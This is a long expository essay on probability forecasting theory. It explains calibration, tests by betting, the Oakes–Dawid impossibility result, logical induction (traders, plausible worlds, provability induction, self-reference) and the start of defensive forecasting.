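# Logical induction, defensive forecasting, multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability: how the theories relate and why they stayed apart

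## Probability forecasts, calibration and tests by betting

Logical induction comes from AI alignment research, defensive forecasting from work on the foundations of probability, and multicalibration, with the closely related outcome indistinguishability, from theoretical computer science. Each is a theory of what makes probability forecasts good, and each starts with a fixed set of tests for systematic error in the forecasts. The question is whether a forecaster can pass every test, not whether a forecast equals the "true" probability of an event, which may not even exist.

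The tests have to cover many forecasts, because a single one is almost impossible to prove wrong. If the forecast is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, neither rain nor sunshine disproves it. But Foster and Hart (2022) point out in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* that if, over a long record, it rained on only 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, something is wrong with the forecasts.

### The forecasting game

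The standard setting is a game played in rounds. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes its simplest form. In each round, the forecaster first sees a context, which is whatever information is available, such as satellite images, a borrower's file, or only the round number. The forecaster then announces a probability p between 0 and 1 that the outcome will be 1. The outcome y arrives, either 0 or 1, and the next round begins with everyone able to see the full record.

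This description applies wherever the outcomes come from. They might be coin tosses or the weather, or an opponent might read each forecast and then pick the outcome that makes the forecast look worst. A guarantee that holds against such an opponent also holds for the weather, which is why much of this literature assumes the worst case.

In the example used throughout, the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, and one forecaster predicts 0.5 in every round.

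### Calibration

The crudest test checks whether the average forecast over T rounds is close to the average outcome. Perdomo and Recht show that this test is easy to pass. If a forecaster says 0 in the first round and then always repeats the previous outcome, the average forecast is within 1/T of the average outcome on any sequence. If the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, this forecaster is completely wrong in every round after the first but still passes, because the errors cancel.

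Calibration is harder to satisfy because it splits the record by forecast. For each value p that the forecaster has used, let f(p) be the fraction of rounds with that forecast in which the outcome was 1. The forecaster is calibrated if f(p) is close to p for every p it uses regularly. The calibration score is the average of the gaps |f(p) − p|, each weighted by the share of rounds in which the forecast was p. Calibration means that this score goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The copying forecaster fails this test badly, since the outcome is nearly always 1 when it forecasts 0.

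The forecaster who always says 0.5 is calibrated, despite missing an obvious pattern in the outcomes. This forecaster uses only one value, so calibration only needs to be checked there. Exactly half the outcomes are 1 after any even number of rounds, and after an odd number T the fraction of 1s differs from 0.5 by 1/(2T).

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use the same example (theirs begins with a 1) to distinguish calibration from refinement, which people tend to confuse. They score forecasts by the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², which is exactly the sum of a calibration score with squared gaps and a refinement score. The refinement score is the variance of the outcomes among rounds with the same forecast, so it is low when the forecaster has grouped together rounds with similar outcomes. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a calibration score of about 0 and a Brier score of 0.25.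 A forecaster who says 0.25 in odd rounds and 0.75 in even ones is miscalibrated, since the outcome is always 0 in odd rounds and 1 in even ones, but has sorted the rounds perfectly and gets a Brier score of only 0.0625.

Calibration matters mostly because it lets other people use the forecasts. Foster and Hart's forecast-hedging paper gives the example of a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar city and hears the local chance of rain. If the forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can decide at what percentage an umbrella is worth carrying and apply that rule anywhere, without first studying the local forecaster's habits. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, make this precise. Suppose someone treats the forecasts as true probabilities and always takes the action that looks best. Calibration is equivalent to the guarantee that, whatever bounded payoffs this person has, no other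 rule for turning forecasts into actions would have done noticeably better in hindsight. This guarantee is modest, because it only covers rules based on the forecast, and a forecast of 0.5 every day can't reveal a pattern in the weather.

### Tests as bets

Another way to test a forecaster is to treat the forecasts as betting odds and try to make money. Shafer (2021), in *Testing by betting*, imagines someone who doubts a weather forecaster and starts with one dollar. Each day the doubter buys a bet at the price the forecaster's probabilities imply, never risking more than the current holdings. If the dollar has grown to a thousand dollars after a year or two, that is strong evidence against the forecaster.

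For outcomes of 0 and 1 the arithmetic is short. A ticket that pays 1 if the outcome is 1 costs p, the forecast. The bettor, whom this literature calls Sceptic, buys s tickets (a negative s means selling them), and so

new capital = old capital + s × (y − p).

Suppose the forecast is right, so the chance of a 1 is p. Sceptic then gains s(1 − p) with probability p and loses sp with probability 1 − p, so the expected gain is ps(1 − p) − (1 − p)sp = 0. This holds for every s, so Sceptic can't expect to profit from any bet at these odds, or from any scheme for choosing bets from the past record.

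If the forecasts are the true probabilities and Sceptic can never go into debt, the chance that one dollar ever grows to C dollars by luck is at most 1/C. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, also give a converse due to the mathematician Jean Ville. If the forecaster's probabilities give an event a chance below some small number e, Sceptic has a strategy that turns one dollar into more than 1/e dollars whenever that event happens. Ordinary statistical tests reject a hypothesis when something happens that is very unlikely under it, so betting can reject a hypothesis whenever they can. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace the principle back at least to Ville's work of 1939.

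Calibration itself turns into a bet. Pick a value, say 0.7, and let Sceptic stake a small fraction e of the current capital on the outcome 1 whenever the forecast is near 0.7, and nothing otherwise. If 1s turn up too often after such forecasts, the capital grows exponentially. Vovk and colleagues run the argument the other way round. If the capital never exceeds C, then over the W rounds with a forecast near 0.7 the average of y − p is at most about

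(ln C)/(eW) + e.

The first term vanishes as W grows, and Sceptic can make the second arbitrarily small. The opposite bet bounds errors in the other direction. A forecaster who prevents all such bettors from getting rich is therefore calibrated to within the tolerance e.

In the alternating example, a bettor of this kind cannot make money against the forecaster who always says 0.5. The size of the stake depends only on the forecast, which never changes, so wins and losses alternate and the capital slowly shrinks. If Sceptic also looks at the round number, and stakes everything on 0 in odd rounds and on 1 in even rounds, the capital doubles every round at these odds, and one dollar becomes 1,024 dollars after ten rounds.

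The forecasts were the same in both cases, and only the permitted bets changed. Whether a forecaster counts as good therefore depends on the test class, which is the set of tests it has to pass. Much of the difference between the theories in this field comes from their choice of test class.

### Why no deterministic forecaster is always calibrated

In 1985 the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic forecasting procedure is calibrated on every possible sequence. A procedure is deterministic if the past record and the context completely determine its next forecast.

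An adversary can look at each forecast and answer with a 1 if the forecast is below 0.5 and with a 0 otherwise. If the forecaster always says 0.5, for example, the adversary always answers 0. For each value the forecaster uses, the outcomes are then all 1s or all 0s, and the fraction of 1s differs from the forecast by at least 0.5. The calibration score therefore never falls below 0.5.

Vovk and colleagues credit this threshold version to Dawid. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, gave a slightly different argument. Dawid had proved in 1982 that a coherent Bayesian, who starts from a probability distribution over all sequences and updates it by the rules of probability, must be certain that their forecasts will turn out calibrated. Oakes argued that no starting distribution is calibrated for every sequence, because whichever one is chosen, it could rain with some probability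 f(a) different from a whenever the forecast is a.

The adversary needs only the forecasting procedure, which it can run to learn the next forecast. Vovk (2006) notes an odd consequence in the lecture slides *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*. If the procedure is computable, the bad sequence seems to be computable too, so some other algorithm could predict it perfectly even though the procedure under attack is wrong every time.

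### Two ways out

In his slides, Vovk calls the two known ways around this result "cheats". One changes what the forecaster may do, and the other changes what the tests may depend on.

Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) lets the forecaster randomise. The forecaster chooses a probability distribution over forecasts and draws from it, and the adversary must settle the outcome without seeing the draw. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51, the threshold trick no longer works, because the adversary cannot arrange for 1s to follow the 0.49s and 0s to follow the 0.51s. About the same mix of outcomes follows each forecast. Both forecasts are nearly right if that mix is about half 1s and half 0s, and otherwise the forecaster moves to other forecasts. Foster and Vohra proved that a randomising forecaster can bring the calibration error as close to zero as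 desired on any sequence.

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that a forecaster who randomises can be approximately calibrated against any adversary. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, including the odds of any coins the adversary tosses. The forecaster can then announce the actual chance of a 1 in each round, rounded to one of N evenly spaced values, and will be approximately calibrated by the law of large numbers. With finitely many possible forecasts and finitely many rounds, the contest is a finite two-player game, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies. The theorem implies that if the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy of the adversary, then one randomised strategy is good against all of them. Hart shows that N³ rounds are enough for an expected calibration score of at most 1/N, so 1,000 rounds are enough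 for a score of a tenth. The proof shows that a strategy exists without constructing it, though others have since found simple explicit ones. By Hart's account, several journals rejected the original result without review because it "cannot be true". It was written up as a technical report in 1991 and published in 1998.

The forecaster needs very little randomness. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, shows that for outcomes of 0 and 1 the forecaster can draw from just two values, as close together as one likes. But V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, proves that if the possible forecasts always stay some distance d apart, an adversary can again force a lasting error of at least d/4.

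Foster and Vohra's forecaster achieves calibration without any knowledge of the weather. The survey *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) raises the worry that an uninformed meteorologist with the right procedure can mimic an informed one. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone cannot separate expertise from uninformative procedures. This seems right, and it is a reason to want richer test classes than calibration provides.

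The other way out is to keep the forecasts deterministic and allow only tests that vary continuously with the forecast. The threshold adversary succeeds because ordinary calibration treats forecasts of 0.4999 and 0.5 as separate groups. A continuous test must instead give nearly equal forecasts nearly equal weight. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) describes a 2004 version by Sham Kakade and Dean Foster, "weak calibration", in which the weights may change only at a limited rate as the forecast changes. Deterministic procedures can guarantee weak calibration. Vovk and colleagues show that when such a procedure faces the threshold adversary, the forecasts approach 0.5 from both sides while the outcomes keep flipping. Only someone who could read the forecasts to unlimited precision would still see the error. Vovk credits the idea to Leonid Levin in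 1976, and says that Kakade and Foster, and then Vovk's own group, rediscovered it decades later.

Continuity works because it guarantees a fixed point, which is an input that the function returns unchanged. The graph of any continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself starts on or above the diagonal line where output equals input and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. L. E. J. Brouwer proved the general version, for any number of dimensions, in 1912. If the input is the forecast and the output is the chance of a 1 that follows, a fixed point is a forecast that equals that chance. Dawid's adversary has no fixed point because its function is 1 until the forecast reaches 0.5 and then drops to 0, jumping over the diagonal. Oakes's f must also have a jump somewhere, since its output never equals its input.

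A forecasting procedure applies the same fact to its own record. For each candidate forecast, it computes how the tests, given past errors, would adjust it. If the tests are continuous, so is the adjustment, and the procedure announces a candidate that needs none. If there is no such candidate, every adjustment goes in the same direction, and the procedure announces the endpoint in that direction, 0 or 1. Foster and Hart's forecast-hedging paper divides the known calibration results into those that use minimax and randomized forecasts and those that use fixed points and no randomness. They consider fixed points harder to compute, but the fixed-point guarantee holds even if the opponent sees the forecast before choosing the outcome.

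### Limiting tests by computing time

Besides requiring a test to be continuous, we can limit how much computation it uses, a kind of limit central to computer science. The usual limit is polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. For an input of size 100, n³ is a million steps, which a laptop finishes almost instantly, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ steps, more than any computer anyone can build could finish. Polynomial time is a crude but workable definition of feasible computation, since it also includes procedures that are far too slow to use, such as one that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps.

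Checking whether a round is odd or even takes almost no time, so a forecaster who must satisfy all polynomial-time bettors cannot keep forecasting 0.5 on the alternating sequence. By the same standard, 0.5 is a fine forecast for the output of a secure cryptographic generator, because no polynomial-time bettor can make money from the pattern in it.

In 2005 Vovk, Takemura and Shafer published defensive forecasting, a method of choosing each forecast so that a given continuous betting strategy cannot profit. In 2016 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment, released logical induction, a method of pricing mathematical sentences so that no polynomial-time trader can exploit the prices. Multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups at once, followed in 2017–18, and outcome indistinguishability in 2020.

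## Logical induction: prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Someone can know exactly which program a computer is running and still not know what it will print. Suppose the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. The answer follows from the definition of π, but a person who hasn't done the calculation can only guess. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, call this logical uncertainty and distinguish it from empirical uncertainty, which thinking alone cannot remove. They ask what probabilities a reasoner should give to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them.

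Ordinary probability theory doesn't help here. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Every theorem follows from 1 + 1 = 2 together with the axioms, so a reasoner who obeys this rule must be as sure of every theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the 87,653rd digit of π is odd, the reasoner must be certain of that before calculating anything.

The usual argument for those laws has the same flaw. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person accepting them but together lose money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that people's probabilities should obey the laws because otherwise a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against them. But as Ellery Eells noted in 1990, the bookmaker only needs to know a logical fact that the other person doesn't. Anyone who has computed the digit of π can make a sure profit from someone who hasn't, so only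 a reasoner who knows every logical consequence is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting argument but restrict the bookmaker to strategies that a program can produce in polynomial time.

"Logical Induction" also aims to give sentences informative probabilities before proofs are found. A simple method gives every sentence probability 0 and changes it to 1 when a proof is found. In the limit, this assigns probability 1 to exactly the provable sentences, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a probability before there is a proof.

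### Prices, traders and plausible worlds

The proofs come from a deductive process, a program that adds a finite batch of proved sentences to a list each day. The standard example uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. The list on day n contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. This process is very slow, but it reaches every theorem eventually.

Each day the forecaster gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1. This is both its probability for the sentence and the cost of a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A trader is a rule that picks finitely many sentences each day and decides how many shares of each to buy or sell. Buying s shares of a sentence φ at price p changes the trader's wealth by s × (φ − p), where φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. This is Sceptic's bet from the forecasting game,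 with the truth of a sentence as the outcome.

Traders have to be efficient and continuous. Efficiency means a trader prepares its order for day n in time polynomial in n. Continuity means the order may depend on all prices so far, including today's, but a tiny change in prices must not make the order jump. Formally, the trader submits a formula built from prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking maximums and dividing by numbers no smaller than 1. The order is the value of this formula at the actual prices.

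Scoring bets is harder here than scoring weather forecasts, because Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some sentences, and bets on those sentences never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings using "worlds". A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence proved by then true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Plausible worlds can contain contradictions that nobody has found yet, but new theorems gradually rule worlds out. For example, the digit of π is odd in some plausible worlds and even in others until the deductive process settles it.

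A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, when its holdings are valued on every day and in every world plausible on that day. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose φ costs 0.5 and "not φ" costs 0.3. A trader can buy one share of each for 0.8. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth 1 and the trader gains 0.2:

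(φ − 0.5) + ((1 − φ) − 0.3) = 0.2.

The trader needs no opinion about φ and doesn't need to know what it means. If the prices stay like this, a trader who repeats the purchase every day gains 20 dollars in 100 days, and the gain keeps growing without limit. If the forecaster corrects the prices after 50 days, the gain stops at 10 dollars, and the trader has not exploited the prices. A forecaster can therefore make any finite number of mistakes and still satisfy the criterion.

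Worlds matter most for undecidable sentences. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but cannot prove or refute either sentence alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30, for a total of 5 dollars. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list of theorems, at least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining world, so the shares are together worth at least 10 dollars. The trader is at least 5 dollars ahead, although no proof will ever make either share pay out. A rule that counted only settled bets would not detect this mispricing.

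### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor and give an algorithm for one. The algorithm is easiest to understand by starting with a single trader whose formula for the day is already known.

The aim is to find prices at which this trader cannot profit. Consider an adjustment that raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The trader's purchases and sales vary continuously with prices, so the adjustment does too, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys shares of a sentence only if their price is already 1, since otherwise the adjustment would raise it. Likewise, the trader sells only at a price of 0. Neither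 trade can make a profit, because a share is always worth between 0 and 1 dollar.

For example, if a trader orders 2 × (0.6 − p) shares of a sentence at price p, the adjustment leaves the price unchanged only at 0.6, where the trader orders nothing. If a trader buys one share whatever the price, the unchanged price is 1.

Brouwer's theorem shows that suitable prices exist but not how to find them, and they may be irrational numbers. The algorithm therefore approximates them. On day n it goes through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. Such a list exists because, by continuity, any prices close enough to the fixed point will work. Each check is finite because the trader's order involves finitely many sentences, which have only finitely many combinations of truth values. Over all days the trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8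 + …, which is one dollar.

But a logical inductor has to withstand infinitely many traders, so the algorithm merges them into one. It gives each trader a budget of b dollars before adding up their orders, because otherwise one trader's endless losses could cancel out another's gains. Each day it scales down each trader's order, if necessary, so that its holdings cannot be worth less than −b dollars in any plausible world, and it shuts out a trader that has already lost the whole budget. Since a trader that exploits the prices has limited losses by definition, some budget is large enough never to affect it.

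The algorithm also needs a list of all efficient traders, but there is no general way to tell whether a program always runs in polynomial time. So it lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stops the program in each pair after the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid order by then, it doesn't trade that day. Every efficient trader appears on this list.

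Garrabrant and colleagues call the merged trader the trading firm. Starting on day k, it includes a copy of the kth trader on the list for every whole-number budget b, with the copy's orders multiplied by 1/2^(k+b). These weights shrink so fast that even if every copy loses its whole budget, the firm loses only 2 dollars. If one trader's possible gains are unlimited, the firm gets a fixed fraction of them and loses at most 2 dollars on the others. So if any efficient trader exploits the prices, the firm does too.

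Each day, the algorithm works out the firm's order as a formula and searches for prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. The firm never gains more than a dollar in total, so it does not exploit the prices, and neither does any efficient trader.

This still allows large profits. The firm gains at most 1 dollar, and the other traders' losses cost it at most 2 dollars, so the argument shows only that the kth trader with budget b gains no more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the fiftieth trader on the list, with a budget of one dollar, that limit is nearly seven quadrillion dollars.

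### What the criterion implies

The proofs of the theorems about logical inductors all show that if the prices lacked some good property, an efficient trader could exploit them. These traders are easiest to describe as acting at sharp thresholds, but the full proofs use gradual changes instead to keep the traders continuous.

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high, gaining at least 0.2 per cycle. The trader must never hold more than one share. If it bought 10 shares in one cycle, 100 in the next, 1,000 in the one after and so on, its possible losses would have no limit and it would not count as exploiting the prices.

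**Coherence in the limit.** The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If the price of a theorem settled at 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, gaining 0.1 each time. If the axioms rule out φ and ψ both being true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" must equal the sum of the limiting prices of φ and ψ. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying the cheaper side and selling the more expensive one. A 1964 result by Haim Gaifman implies that limiting prices meeting conditions like these define a probability distribution over all the worlds consistent with the axioms.

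The limiting price of an undecidable sentence is also strictly between 0 and 1. If the price converged to 0, a trader could buy one share below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8 and so on, spending at most one dollar in total. The sentence remains true in some plausible world, where the trader owns an ever-growing number of shares worth a dollar each. The shares never pay out, so the result depends on accepting their value in plausible worlds as the right measure of wealth.

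The simpler a sentence is, the further its price is guaranteed to stay from 0. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if the axioms do not refute a sentence, its limiting price is at least C/2^k, where k is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a fixed constant. This resembles Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which gives more weight to patterns that shorter programs can generate. If we add new symbols to the language to stand for observations, the limiting prices predict those observations about as well as Solomonoff's method does.

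**Provability induction.** This theorem shows that prices of provable sentences can approach 1 before their proofs appear. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove this in general. For each n, the sentence "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down and can be proved by running the program, but the proof may take far longer than n days to appear. The theorem implies that the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1, however slow the program is.

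The argument uses a trader that buys a share whenever today's sentence costs less than 1 − ε, for some small fixed ε, waits until that sentence is proved, and then starts again. It never has more than a dollar at stake. If the price were below 1 − ε infinitely often, the trader would make infinitely many trades and gain at least ε on each. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the way the mathematician G. H. Hardy could start to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new claims before checking them, once he had checked enough of the earlier, unproved ones.

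Similarly, the prices of "the program outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" come to add up to 1 long before the program finishes, even if there is no good way to guess which is right. If they added up to 0.9, a trader could buy one share of each for a total of 0.9 and receive 1 whichever was right.

The theorem covers any sequence of provable sentences that a program can list in polynomial time. It describes how the prices behave in the long run along the sequence, but does not guarantee that any particular sentence will have a high price by a given time.

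**Calibration and unbiasedness.** Calibration is harder for mathematics than for weather, because a forecaster may have to make many forecasts before learning the first answer. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which one unpredictable fact about π determines the first sentence, another determines the next 10, another the next 100, and so on. If each fact is as uncertain as a coin toss, 0.5 is the right price for every sentence. But after a large true block, most of the sentences priced at 0.5 so far have been true, and a large false block then reverses this. The forecaster looks badly calibrated most of the time, even though no better forecasts were available.

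The general theorem is therefore fairly weak. It concerns the weighted average of (price − truth) over sentences that the axioms can decide, where an efficient rule computes the weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to infinity. This average comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, so if it converges, it converges to 0. Because the weights may depend continuously on the prices, they can pick out the days when the price was near 0.8, which turns the theorem into a statement about calibration.

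Feedback gives a stronger result. If an efficient program can work out each answer before the next forecast that counts, the average error converges to 0. A trader can then use the calibration bet from the forecasting game, staking a small fraction of its current capital each time. Each bet settles before the next one, so the trader always knows how much it has and can never lose more than it started with. If the prices were repeatedly too low on average, its capital would grow without limit.

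**Learning pseudorandom frequencies.** If some digits of π cannot be predicted efficiently, a sensible reasoner should give each of them a 10% chance of being a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues take the digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the fourth position already has far too many digits to write out. They call a sequence of decidable sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if no permitted weighting picks out a subsequence that is true more or less often than p. On any such sequence, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p. Applying this result to π requires assuming that the chosen digits are pseudorandom.

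The trader here buys when the price is below p − ε, and never has more than one share's worth of unsettled bets. Its own purchases are a permitted weighting, so the sentences it chooses to buy must also be true with frequency p. About a fraction p of its shares therefore pay a dollar, and it gains at least about ε per share. Provability induction is the special case where p is 1. A more general version requires the frequency to hold only on subsequences spaced out enough for earlier answers to arrive, and it gives the right price of 0.5 in the example with growing blocks.

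**Self-trust.** A program computes the prices, so some sentences are about the prices. This lets Garrabrant and colleagues define an expected value for a future price, or for any other unknown number X between 0 and 1. On day n, the expected value of X is the average price of the sentences "X is greater than 0", "X is greater than 1/n", and so on up to "X is greater than (n − 1)/n". They prove that for sentences listed by an efficient program, today's price comes to match today's expected value of the price on a given later day.

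Suppose instead that φ costs 0.5 today while its expected price next month is 0.6. A trader can buy φ and sell, for about 0.6, a bundle of shares that pays out φ's price next month. Next month it sells φ at that price, which covers what it owes on the bundle, and it keeps the initial difference of about 0.1.

The self-trust theorem shows, roughly, that today's probability for φ, conditional on its later price being above 0.95, is at least 0.95, even if φ's unconditional probability today is low.

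### The sentence about its own price

Self-reference can also make sentences hard to price. With a technique due to Kurt Gödel, one can write a sentence in arithmetic that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5. This sentence poses the same problem as Dawid's threshold adversary, but no opponent is needed, because anyone who prices all the sentences of arithmetic has to price this one too.

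If the price is 0.3, the sentence is true and buyers gain 0.7 per share. If the price is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and sellers gain at least 0.5. A trader that bought one share at any price below 0.5 and sold one at any other price would profit at every price. The algorithm's adjustment would push every price below 0.5 up to 1 and every other price down to 0, so every price would change.

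A continuous trader cannot switch so abruptly. If it buys one share at 0.49 and sells one at 0.51, its order must pass through zero at some price in between, where it doesn't trade. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth such sentence on day n tends to 0.5. If the threshold is 0.8 instead, the price tends to 0.8 and falls just below the threshold often enough that these sentences look 80% likely to be true. No efficient trader can find a useful pattern in when this happens.

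Each of these sentences is still either true or false, and anyone who computes the day's price exactly can tell which. Logical induction sets the price so close to the threshold that the permitted traders cannot act on the difference. Excluding traders who could act on it restricts the tests more than a limit on computing time alone would, because comparing a number with 0.5 takes almost no time. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that something like continuity is necessary if the prices are to be accurate about themselves. The example supports their argument, because the threshold trader can exploit any price.

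Self-trust must be stated with the same care. A sentence can be true exactly when its own price next month is below 0.5. If that price is at least 0.5, the sentence is false, so today's reasoner should not defer to the price. The self-trust theorem avoids this problem by replacing the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually.

### Limits

The paper lists 17 properties that earlier writers wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. Logical inductors have 12 of them, although Garrabrant and colleagues built in only two: a program can compute the probabilities, and nobody can make a Dutch book against the inductor in practice. They take this as evidence that their criterion captures part of good reasoning. That seems fair, but they also acknowledge that some of the properties hold only in the limit or with errors that may shrink very slowly.

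The criterion requires little at any given time. A logical inductor provably remains a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days, for example by setting them all to 0 on day 23. For a sufficiently expressive theory, there is also no computable bound on how long the price of a theorem can take to get close to 1.

The algorithm is far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compare it to Solomonoff's theory, which no computer can carry out but practical methods can imitate. They hoped that people designing AI systems that reason about programs, or about themselves, could relate their approximations to an ideal method that is known to work. They left open whether a smaller version, with simple traders and a narrow subject, would work well in practice.

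Logical inductors also may never become certain of a general statement, even if every instance of it holds. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "Peano arithmetic has no proof of length at most f(n) that ends in a contradiction" tends to 1. But the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays below 1 forever, because the axioms cannot prove it. No algorithm that is coherent in the limit could do better on every such statement.

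Users also cannot direct a logical inductor towards a particular question. Someone who wants a probability for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, cannot make the algorithm spend its time on related sentences. The algorithm finds patterns by going through every efficient trader in turn, which explains little about how scientists come up with new theories. A shortened version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), adds that the algorithm's method of updating its probabilities is not very transparent.

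Another open problem is how to reason from false assumptions. Before 1994, a mathematician could say sensible things about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. A logical inductor's price for "Fermat's last theorem is false" tends to 0, and nothing guarantees that its probabilities conditional on that sentence are reasonable. This matters for decisions because a program choosing between three actions will take only one, and to compare them it has to consider what would happen if its code produced an output that it does not produce.

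The construction also works with time limits other than polynomial and subjects other than mathematics. If traders were limited to linear time, the algorithm would run faster but learn fewer patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the basic sentences could describe the pixels of a webcam image instead of numbers, with the deductive process reporting what the camera has recorded. The algorithm would then forecast observations, as a weather forecaster does.

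## Defensive forecasting: choosing forecasts that no bet can beat

Vovk and colleagues presented defensive forecasting in January 2005 at a workshop on artificial intelligence and statistics, eleven years before logical induction. The method uses an argument similar to the one behind logical induction, but forecasts observations directly. It starts with a strategy for betting against the forecasts, and chooses each forecast so that this strategy makes no money. It came out of game-theoretic probability, a project to rebuild probability theory on betting games.

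### Laws of probability as betting strategies

According to the strong law of large numbers, if the forecasts p are the true probabilities, the average of y − p tends to 0 with probability one. The law needs "with probability one" because a fair coin could land heads forever. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's 2001 book *Probability and Finance: It's Only a Game!* replaces "with probability one" with a bet: Sceptic has a strategy that starts with one dollar, never risks debt, and makes Sceptic infinitely rich if the average does not tend to 0. This version doesn't mention true probabilities, so it makes sense even if there are none.

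The basic strategy buys e tickets for every dollar Sceptic currently holds, where e is a small number. Each round then multiplies the capital by 1 + e(y − p). Because ln(1 + z) is at least z − z² when z is between −0.5 and 0.5, the logarithm of the capital after T rounds is at least

e × (sum of the errors y − p) − e²T.

If the average error is above 2e, this is more than e²T, so the capital grows exponentially for as long as the bias lasts. Suppose a forecaster says 0.5 in every round but 60% of the outcomes are 1s. With e = 0.2, each 1 multiplies the capital by 1.1 and each 0 multiplies it by 0.9. After 1,000 rounds, $1 grows to about $3.4 million.

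Sceptic doesn't know in advance how large the bias will be or in which direction, so the full strategy divides the first dollar among infinitely many accounts. Some accounts bet on 1 and others on 0, with smaller and smaller values of e. None of them can go into debt, and at least one grows without limit if the average error doesn't tend to 0.

Shafer and Vovk's book gives similar strategies for other classical results, such as the central limit theorem. These strategies are all continuous in the forecast or can easily be made continuous, and Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural law of classical probability has a continuous strategy. In *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues connect this continuity to Brouwer's principle that computable functions of real numbers are continuous. If a program receives a forecast of exactly 0.5 as a series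 of better and better approximations, it can never rule out that the forecast is slightly below 0.5. The program can easily apply a sharp threshold only if the forecaster writes the number exactly, for example as a fraction.

### Turning a bet into a forecast

Shafer and Vovk had used betting strategies to prove laws about forecasts. The 2005 paper reverses the argument, starting with a betting strategy and finding forecasts that defeat it.

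Before each forecast, Sceptic must now reveal how many tickets S(p) they will buy at every possible forecast p. The forecaster then announces p, the outcome y arrives, and Sceptic's capital changes by S(p)(y − p). Vovk and colleagues prove that if S is continuous, the forecaster can always choose p so that the capital does not rise, whichever outcome follows.

The proof is short. If S(p) is 0 for some p between 0 and 1, the forecaster announces that p, Sceptic buys nothing, and the capital stays the same. If S is never 0, then it is always positive or always negative, by the intermediate value theorem, because S is continuous. If S is always positive, the forecaster announces 1, so Sceptic pays a dollar for each ticket, and a ticket never pays more than a dollar. If S is always negative, the forecaster announces 0, so Sceptic sells tickets for nothing. Sceptic can't make a profit in either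 case.

So any law of probability with a continuous betting strategy can be turned into a forecasting algorithm. Vovk and colleagues call this a "meta-theorem". The forecaster plays against the chosen law's strategy and keeps the strategy's capital from ever rising above the initial dollar, so the law holds on every sequence of outcomes.

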